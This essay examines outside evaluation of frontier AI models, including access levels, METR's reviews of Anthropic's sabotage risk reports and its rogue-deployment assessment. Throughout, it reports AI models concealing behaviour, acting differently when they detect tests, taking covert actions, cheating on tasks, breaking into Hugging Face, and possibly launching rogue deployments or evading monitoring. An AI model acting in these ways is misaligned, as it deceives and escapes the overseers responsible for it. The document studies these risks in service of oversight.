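This is some evidence against the view that white-box access matters most, but it doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. Several of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, unlike a backdoor with a secret trigger. The experiment also tested for bad habits rather than dangerous capabilities, for which fine-tuning is probably more useful than reading activations. The investigator agent may also have limited the results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good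 evidence that the agent failed to use, because it called the tool too rarely, couldn't tell signal from noise, or never turned the evidence into a hypothesis. Human specialists might do better with the same activations.

The success rates probably won't carry over to real models. With a helper model, text completion succeeded against more than 80% of the versions trained on documents, but it lost most of its advantage against those trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

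On this evidence, evaluators negotiating access might first ask for an interface that accepts raw text or lets them write the start of the model's answer, with enough queries to try many prompts. The three best tools need this but not the model's weights, so it is a much smaller request than white-box access.

### Models that recognise a test

The *AuditBench* models hide a behaviour when asked about it. A separate problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness, occurs when a model changes its behaviour because it has worked out that it is being tested. The main argument in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) is based on this problem. Apollo Research wrote the paper with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage works.

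Apollo's evidence comes partly from an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions. Removing passages in which the model speculated about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary access could not have done this experiment, because it requires changing the reasoning text while the model is working.

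Reading the reasoning text isn't enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated such awareness in only 0.8%. In later work with another technique for turning activations into readable text, Anthropic found unspoken signs 16% of the time.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It wants them to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer suppresses the internal signals of evaluation awareness during its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to run the model in the same state. More generally, their access should be equivalent to that of the developer's internal evaluators, unless the developer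 can show that they don't need it.

This parity rule seems the strongest part of the proposal. Anthropic measured the 6.5% on its own model with its own tools, and outsiders have to take the number on trust. Since Anthropic evidently thought a black-box test was inadequate for its own purposes, it is hard to argue that such a test is adequate for everyone else.

The case for activations as a remedy is weaker. Apollo says that training suppresses activations less easily than it suppresses outputs, but it gives no measurement of the difference, and it has a professional interest in the access it is asking for. An evaluator who uses a developer's altered version of a model also has to trust that the alteration does what the developer claims. In *AuditBench*, adjusting activations towards honesty made the investigator considerably less successful. That technique was different and had a different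 purpose, but the result suggests that evaluators should check such tools before relying on them.

### Access levels and assurance levels

"More access" is too vague for a contract or a regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues suggest what that might mean. They treat model access, information and time separately, then combine them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

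| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fully custom fine-tuning, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, how the safeguards perform, the developer's assertions about internal tests | Tool settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | Make-up of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on which staff can use the model |
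| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Gradients measure how a small change in the model or its input would change the result.

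More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. An evaluator with three days can make little use of four hundred pages of internal documents. But word probabilities do help when time is short, because the evaluator needs fewer samples.

Charnock and colleagues present Level 1 as current best practice and think Level 2 is "clearly within reach". Developers had already granted most of the kinds of access Level 2 includes, though rarely all together. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had let the British and American government institutes examine several versions of their filters and details of how the safeguards worked. For Level 3, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case where an outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. They wrote in January 2026 using only public information, so they may have missed private arrangements. According to NPR, the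 first partnership to promise outside evaluators employee-like access, between Anthropic and Accenture, came eight months later.

In the time row, unlike the others, the lowest level is closer to a recommendation than to a description of what developers had been doing. Charnock and colleagues took the 20 days for that level from the code of practice, and they found no developer that had given more. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which puts that evaluation below Level 1.

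Access alone doesn't determine how much to trust an audit's conclusion. An auditor may see many documents and still be unable to tell whether they are complete. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) therefore rank audits by how much the auditor has to take for granted.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one system's properties. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they would like the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the risks of the company as a whole. At AAL-3, the auditor relies on fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company about anything that matters.

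One detail in SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far away AAL-4 is. SecureBio had several checkpoints and presented results for the one that "was stated to be" the likely launch version. That was probably true, but an auditor who wants to rule out deception must verify for herself that the model she tested is the one customers will use, that nobody has removed any logs, and that the company isn't running a more capable model elsewhere.

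Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and they want funders to pay for research and developers to take part in trials. One technical problem is that methods for proving facts about a computation without revealing its contents are still too inefficient for very large models. Organisationally, a developer would have to open its internal records to people trying to detect whether it is lying. Understandably, no developer has volunteered for this, though some might eventually agree to it.

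### AEF-1 and the four days with GPT-6 Astra

Evaluators have also written their own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1, which sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations and lists questions for the evaluator to answer publicly. One condition is enough technical access for the test being run, so a study of refusals may need only queries. AEF-1 recommends fine-tuning access when customers will be able to fine-tune the model. Under AEF-1, evaluators should also get the system prompt, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant.

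SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published how it applies it. It asks for model versions as close as possible to the release version, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods and controls its analysis. Developers see the report in advance and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio states in the report whether redactions affect the conclusions, and says so if it thinks its access was insufficient.

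OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. According to NPR, SecureBio wrote in its AEF-1 disclosure that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days and that it had narrowed its assessment accordingly. OpenAI then gave it four business days, or six calendar days. In April, SecureBio had eight calendar days with GPT-5.5.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects this to get worse.

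AEF-1 made the shortfall public, which is an improvement on 2023, when readers depended on OpenAI to say what ARC had and hadn't been able to test. Anyone who reads the disclosure can see that the findings come from a fifth of the time the standard mentions. But SecureBio still did not get the other 16 days, and a "minimum" is weak if an evaluator can fall 80% short of it and simply report the shortfall. If SecureBio had refused to go ahead, Astra would presumably have come out on schedule with less outside testing of its biological risks. Doing a narrower assessment and publishing the conditions was probably the better choice, though if every evaluator makes that choice, developers have little reason to offer more time.

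A longer window creates problems for the developer beyond a delayed launch. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts 20 business days ahead may end up testing something quite different from the final product. To address this, the evaluator can build and debug the tests on an early checkpoint, then rerun them on the final version. Brundage and colleagues also propose that every audit conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes.

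### Protecting the developer's secrets and the evaluator's tests

Developers also worry about what evaluators could take from them. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure. The worst case is theft of the weights, but more limited access can also expose sensitive information. A skilled attacker can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities it returns. An evaluator who has found a way past the filters has a method that criminals would want, and one with a helpful-only model could misuse it directly. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

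Access also takes work from the developer's staff, who have to set it up, monitor it and answer questions, as Anthropic found in its pilot with ARC. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using a common standard so that the two sides don't negotiate every contract from the beginning. That should help with the paperwork, but it won't do much to reduce the engineering work of keeping an unreleased model running for outsiders in the busiest weeks before a launch.

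Technical measures can largely address the fear of theft. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run almost any analysis on the model through the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. Working on site achieves something similar. Developers can also borrow routine precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, permissions limited to what each evaluator needs, and records of every file opened. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the audit team, under a stricter non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. Auditors who rely on such summaries need some reason to trust the AI system, particularly if the developer built it. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that existing precautions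 can handle the remaining risk at Level 2.

These arrangements are lopsided, however, because a developer can in principle see every test if the evaluator does all its work on the developer's machines. The developer could then train its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores much less meaningful. In biology tests, the questions and answers may also be dangerous in themselves.

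SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares a model's performance on them with that on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks developers may have seen has probably been trained on them or similar ones. SecureBio also puts canary strings, unusual pieces of text that are easy to search for, into its tests and checks whether any tasks have leaked to the public. It withholds the answers and scoring details of its private tests, and reports only overall statistics so that developers can't target individual questions. Its terms forbid developers to train on any part of its evaluations.

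None of this stops a developer from recording the questions as they arrive at its servers. Secure enclaves might, because they let a program run in a sealed area of a computer that the machine's owner can't read. The developer could supply the model and the evaluator the test, and each would see only the agreed results. At present, enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues say privacy tools in general must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can depend on them at scale. Until then, an evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model usually has to show the developer the questions.

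## From 2025: reviewing the developers' own risk reports

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on Claude Opus 4, a model customers were already using. Anthropic argued in the draft that the model was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and it asked METR to comment publicly on the argument. Because this kind of review checks a developer's reasoning, the evaluator has no test questions to reveal. METR had published five such reviews by November 2026.

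### Facts and arguments

In a LessWrong post on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes two jobs. Fact generation means producing new results, for example by testing a model or trying to break into a computer system. Evidence analysis means judging what the existing results imply. Shlegeris finds it odd that writers on auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, so often conflate the two, since the jobs seem to need different skills. He also suspects that when AI becomes really dangerous, outsiders will need to generate only a small share of the relevant facts and developers will report the rest. If he is right, evidence analysts will mostly work with facts supplied by the company they are judging.

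Shlegeris's other main distinction is whether an assessor publishes the facts behind its conclusion. He calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor relies on private facts and publishes only the conclusion, though he doesn't mean this as a criticism and expects to pick a kinder term. The practice lets outsiders learn something about a risk without the developer giving up its secrets. Writing "based on private facts, things look ok" counts as laundering, but stating the facts does not, even if readers can't check them. The hidden facts can belong to the developer or to the assessor.

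Testing a model and reviewing a developer's risk report require the public to trust different people. If an evaluator reports that a model completed three of 20 hacking tasks, readers have to trust that the evaluator ran the tests competently on the right model and, if the tasks are secret, that the tasks were good. If a reviewer reports that a developer's argument is sound and all the evidence is public, readers can check the reasoning themselves, but they still have to trust the developer's facts. If some of the evidence is private, they also have to trust the reviewer's judgement of it.

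Evidence analysis can be done without secret information. Shlegeris classes Redwood's review of OpenAI's training on chains of thought as evidence analysis with no laundering on either side. Such training matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may just learn to stop writing them down. METR did related work on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and in October 2025 it published a summary of its advice to OpenAI on the model's safety experiments. According to METR's *Updates*, the summary covers METR's recommendations and what OpenAI did about them. Advice on method can come early enough to change an experiment, whereas a reviewer of a finished report can usually only point out what the developer should have done.

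### The pilot of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. They define sabotage as a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as by planting a flaw in code or poisoning its successor's training data. They considered nine such pathways and judged the overall risk to be very low but not quite zero. Their case rested on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

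According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft critique by its internal stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also drew up an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to silently lose a dangerous ability and had not penalised it for reasoning about deception in its chain of thought.

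METR could not publish the answers, but it tried to check them. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the official answers, reasoning that they couldn't easily repeat a false one. It managed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, and METR could not directly verify some of the numbers Anthropic gave it.

The checklist did turn up an error, however. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best evidence that such reviews are useful even when the reviewer depends on the developer for facts. A persistent outsider can get a company to recheck its claims and find honest mistakes, though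 this process would have done little to stop a company that wanted to lie.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main doubt was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down, and might recognise tests in the same way. This slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it thought a model with such limited abilities was unlikely to do much harm. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime.

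METR also reviewed the redactions, which were small. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and how its internal research was going. It marked each cut in the text. METR thought the cuts reasonable, since competitors could plausibly have used the details. Only one group of redactions was material to METR's assessment, those about how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public report that it had shared an estimate of the increase with METR. METR relied on that estimate, but the number is not public.

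### March and May 2026: agreement with the conclusion, doubts about the argument

The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read a version with five passages that are missing from the public one, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it is much more critical of how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

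METR had two major objections. First, it doubted Anthropic's alignment tests, because Opus 4.6 could probably tell that the scenarios were artificial and because the tests had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR's infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating differed. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests. Second, it thought Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

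METR says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement in March is a weaker endorsement of the release decision than it might seem.

The review contains examples of what Shlegeris does and doesn't count as laundering. METR had complained that Anthropic did not explain why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained privately, and METR dropped the complaint without publishing the explanation. This is laundering in Shlegeris's sense, because readers can't judge the explanation. METR had also wanted to know how the model scored on a test of rare, deliberate misbehaviour, because Anthropic had said only that its attempt to elicit the ability was inadequate. Anthropic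 replied that the score was low, and METR reported this. That isn't laundering, because readers can see what METR relied on, even though they can't verify it.

In a private answer, Anthropic told METR that one experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

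METR had few objections to the five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, and METR noted that one of these was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic revised its risk report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then wrote a second version of the review that dropped two significant issues and several smaller ones. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This seems right, because if METR had published only the second, readers would have had a better risk report but would not have known how good Anthropic's work was before anyone checked it.

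METR's May review covered a different danger, that AI might automate scientific research, including AI research. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed it could.

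METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this survey result is weak evidence. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic could have reported the same result even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 49%. The survey's title made clear that it was about a danger threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's own experiments had also made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work. AI could also greatly speed up AI research without replacing the researchers, for example by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

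Five employees had first given a more worrying answer. After Anthropic contacted them individually, four chose "Unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR learned this from Anthropic during the May review. In March, METR had written that all five changed their answers, repeating Anthropic's mistake, as even a careful reviewer who relies on a developer's summaries will sometimes do.

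METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to automate a dangerous field of research, and there were no credible reports of the model doing so after months of public use.

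Shlegeris says every assessor in such cases faces a choice between marking a developer down for poor evidence and giving a best guess about the actual risk. If assessors always give their best guess, a developer with something to hide does better by staying quiet. If they mark developers down, people who know more may stop taking them seriously. Some people at Google DeepMind, for example, found AI Lab Watch's ratings less credible after it rated Google poorly on security for disclosing little. In May, METR dealt with this by giving separate verdicts on the evidence and the risk. That seems the best option, though it puts only modest pressure on Anthropic, which could publish a poor argument and still have METR agree with its conclusion.

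### October and November 2026: two levels of access to one report

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into eight claims, half of them at least partly about misalignment that Anthropic might have failed to notice. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose its board, could request an outside review of the report, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so.

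METR reviewed two sections of the report under quite different conditions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR and did not benefit from it. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods and affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who have only the document can find gaps in the argument but are unlikely to discover that a survey answer is missing.

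To review the section on automated research, METR had the private version of the report and a great deal of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research.

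Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review and from a longer METR assessment, published alongside it, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The redactions in the longer document were substantial. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes METR's complaint that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

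A year earlier, METR had seen much less, and the public could check most of what it relied on. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions, but readers could see a smaller share of the evidence. Readers can easily overlook this drawback when an evaluator lists more documents that it has seen.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that withholding evidence about risk does serious harm. She works at METR but was giving her own views. Her main point is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that developers don't make the kind of standard claims an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because other accountants know what rules she applied. Evaluators of AI risk have no such rules, so other researchers need to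 see the evidence to find their mistakes and develop better methods.

However, a developer may share nothing if it expects its secrets to be published. Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. If AI research is already accelerating dangerously, there is a safety reason as well as a commercial one to withhold such information. Cotra still seems right that private judgements can't produce a shared standard, even if they are sometimes the only ones available.

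### What Anthropic could do to the reviews

| Review | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review before publication, on the informal understanding that it would look only for leaks of confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 |
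| May 2026 | Redaction and a veto | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| October 2026 | Redaction and a veto | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its comments, but none to its conclusions |
| November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, with METR free to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on it | METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

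Anthropic let all five reviews be published, including one that called its evidence inadequate. But readers can't infer much from this, because they wouldn't see a vetoed review. The best protection against this was that Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so people could have noticed if either had not appeared. Both times, METR said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

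### Tests before release

METR has also continued to generate facts by testing models itself. It published summaries of its pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and describes both as independent. In Shlegeris's scheme, an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities publishes a score but withholds details of the test, so it is protecting its own secrets rather than the developer's.

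Such tests still depend partly on what the developer tells METR. In 2025, METR gave Anthropic a checklist similar to one it had used to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used it to ask the developer to confirm, for instance, that METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best seen internally. If the developer's answer is wrong, METR may underestimate the model even if it runs its tests perfectly.

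A developer's power to approve an evaluator's text is arguably more dangerous for a test than for a review. Anyone can read a published risk report and look for the same flaws as METR, but if a developer suppresses a bad test result, outsiders have nothing to examine, at least until the model is public. METR acknowledged in May 2026 that earlier arrangements had required it to submit some evaluation reports to companies for review and approval.

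### The Frontier Risk Report

That acknowledgement comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR wrote its own case rather than criticising a developer's. The report covered four developers together: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

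The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR did not tie it to any product launch. METR designed it to assess whole companies and to be repeated at intervals. An evaluator who looks only at new releases can miss a model that a developer uses internally for months before selling it, or never sells.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised its evidence into means (the harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). The evidence included METR's tests, information from the developers, public research, and an exercise in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found some weaknesses.

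METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. This conclusion is more worrying than "very low but not negligible", but the two are compatible, because a small rogue deployment that staff quickly shut down would be alarming without being a catastrophe.

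METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

The companies kept considerable power over the earlier steps. A company could leave without an announcement until it had approved any of its information for publication. It could also have METR redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that these changes removed some interesting supporting details, and that its need for good relationships with developers affected its decisions. It didn't push back on many redactions, and it sometimes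 left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and its right to anonymise let it report a finding without naming the company concerned. Suppose, hypothetically, that three of the companies monitor nearly everything their agents do and the fourth monitors very little. METR might report that practice varies widely and that one company does far less than the others. A legislator would learn that voluntary monitoring is inadequate at one company, which she might never have learned if that company had feared being named. But she wouldn't know which company to question. The other three would get no credit, and the fourth would face no public pressure to improve, although its management would have read the private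 report.

Shlegeris similarly argues that comparisons between companies are useful for pressuring them. But they can be harmful when an assessor mainly wants to inform people about the overall risk and depends on private information, because they give developers more to lose by sharing it. By that reasoning, METR chose well for a first attempt, because its main conclusion is about the state of the leading developers as a group, and readers can use it without knowing which company supplied which fact.

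The right to leave silently is harder to defend. A company that expected to look bad would have had the strongest reason to use it, and readers can't tell from the four names whether a fifth developer started and dropped out. The right also gives a company leverage over an assessor who doesn't want to lose a participant. METR could easily fix this by naming every participant at the start, even if it still reported their information anonymously.

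Anonymity will be harder to justify if METR's forecast is right. It matters little which company might have a small rogue deployment that its staff could shut down. But if one of the four had agents capable of starting a rogue deployment that its staff could not stop, the other three, their governments and the public would urgently need to know which one.

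## The case that evaluators are not independent, and the replies

METR admitted in May 2026 that its need for good relationships with developers had affected its Frontier Risk Report. Some critics are much harsher about the whole field. The angriest think AI could cause human extinction and want governments to ban superintelligence. They argue that charities and taxpayers pay for evaluators to test the companies' products, and that evaluators improve the companies' reputations but can't make them do anything. METR also has critics close to government. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) mentions David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, in its account of the criticism of METR's ties to the industry.

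Part of the campaigners' complaint would stand even if every evaluator were fully independent. They say they know of no model that a company blocked or delayed because of an outsider's findings. They also think companies should have to show that a model is safe, whereas now development continues unless an outsider shows that it is dangerous. Defenders reply that legislators can more easily require outside tests once testers with working methods exist. They point out that American law regulated drugs long before 1962, when it first made companies prove that their drugs worked. Government testers have also found flaws that developers then fixed, although this falls short of blocking a model. All these replies assume that readers can trust what evaluators report, which the critics also dispute.

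### Access that a developer can withdraw

Anyone can test a public model, but only the developer can provide an unreleased one, and the developer sets the date and the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He suggested that evaluators can decide only which terms their dignity lets them accept. When METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, no developer had formally committed to giving it access, although several had let it use non-public models and given it computing credits. According to some of the campaigners, insiders say they can't publicly criticise a company without losing access to its models.

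This testimony is anonymous and second-hand, and the campaigners who report it don't name a company that has cut off an evaluator over a bad report. The threat may be empty, or evaluators may be so careful that no company has had to carry it out. METR's dealings with Anthropic offer some evidence that it is empty. In May 2026 METR publicly said that Anthropic's evidence about automated research did not support the company's conclusion, and later that year Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. However, none of METR's five reviews disputed Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk was low, and a review that called a model too dangerous to sell would be a much harder test of the relationship.

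Redwood says it has less to lose from a break with developers. A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's post about third-party risk assessment compared an assessor to someone whose sibling tells them everything. If the sibling does something seriously wrong and the listener tells their parents, the sibling will stop confiding in them, but keeping quiet makes the listener complicit. A reply on Redwood's behalf agreed that this tension was concerning, but said Redwood mostly did not face it. If developers refused to have any official relationship with Redwood, the reply said, that would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

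That is believable, because Redwood can do much of its safeguards research with models that anyone can use. But Redwood could survive and still lose an investigation, because a Redwood researcher halfway through one at OpenAI needs OpenAI's permission to finish it.

Developers can also come to depend on evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed METR by name when he called for permanent outside access in September 2026. If Anthropic dropped METR a month after a damning report, journalists would know to ask whether the report was the reason. This gives METR some leverage, but only over companies that have made such a promise, and only while people remember it.

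### Free computing

METR uses developers' models free of charge, though it doesn't take payment from them for its assessments. Its website says it receives "significant free tokens" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the work used about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI had requested the investigation after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing and its work with non-public models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

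METR could probably do without the credits. A bill of $400,000 a month would come to $4.8 million a year, about 7% of the $71 million its donors committed in the six months to August 2026, and METR has more trouble finding researchers than money. Paying its own bills would remove one of the easier criticisms to make. METR would still depend on developers for unreleased models, which are not for sale, and for favours such as the unusually high rate limits that let it get through OpenAI's data quickly.

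Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks a functioning evaluation industry should pay evaluators as older industries do. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the outcome, or separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the organisation, and turns down work that would misrepresent its research. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its legal form.

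Outsiders can at least ask how much a fixed fee is, whereas the value of early access to a model is hard to estimate. But Apollo's rules don't cover future contracts, so a developer can pay an evaluator in full for an unfavourable report and then never hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this worry with CNBC (2026) when he asked whether an auditor would lose business after a report that made the company look bad. METR has the same problem, except that it could lose access rather than fees.

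### Donors with a stake in the companies

METR's income has grown fast. CNBC reports that its 2024 tax filing shows contributions of $13.6 million, compared with the $71 million of 2026. The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. On its website, METR thanks The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

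The same page says METR cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It doesn't mention investors, and some of METR's donors have invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. Much of Redwood's money has come from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in the same round. Open Philanthropy also funded OpenAI and was an early funder of Apollo Research.

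Of all the alleged influences, pressure from donors who own part of Anthropic has the least evidence. Such a donor would presumably prefer METR to find that Anthropic's models are safe, but someone who cared only about the value of the shares would be unlikely to pay people to look for problems. Tallinn was funding work on the dangers of AI long before Anthropic existed. The critics describe a motive for donors to interfere but no case in which one did, and METR could survive losing any donor but the largest.

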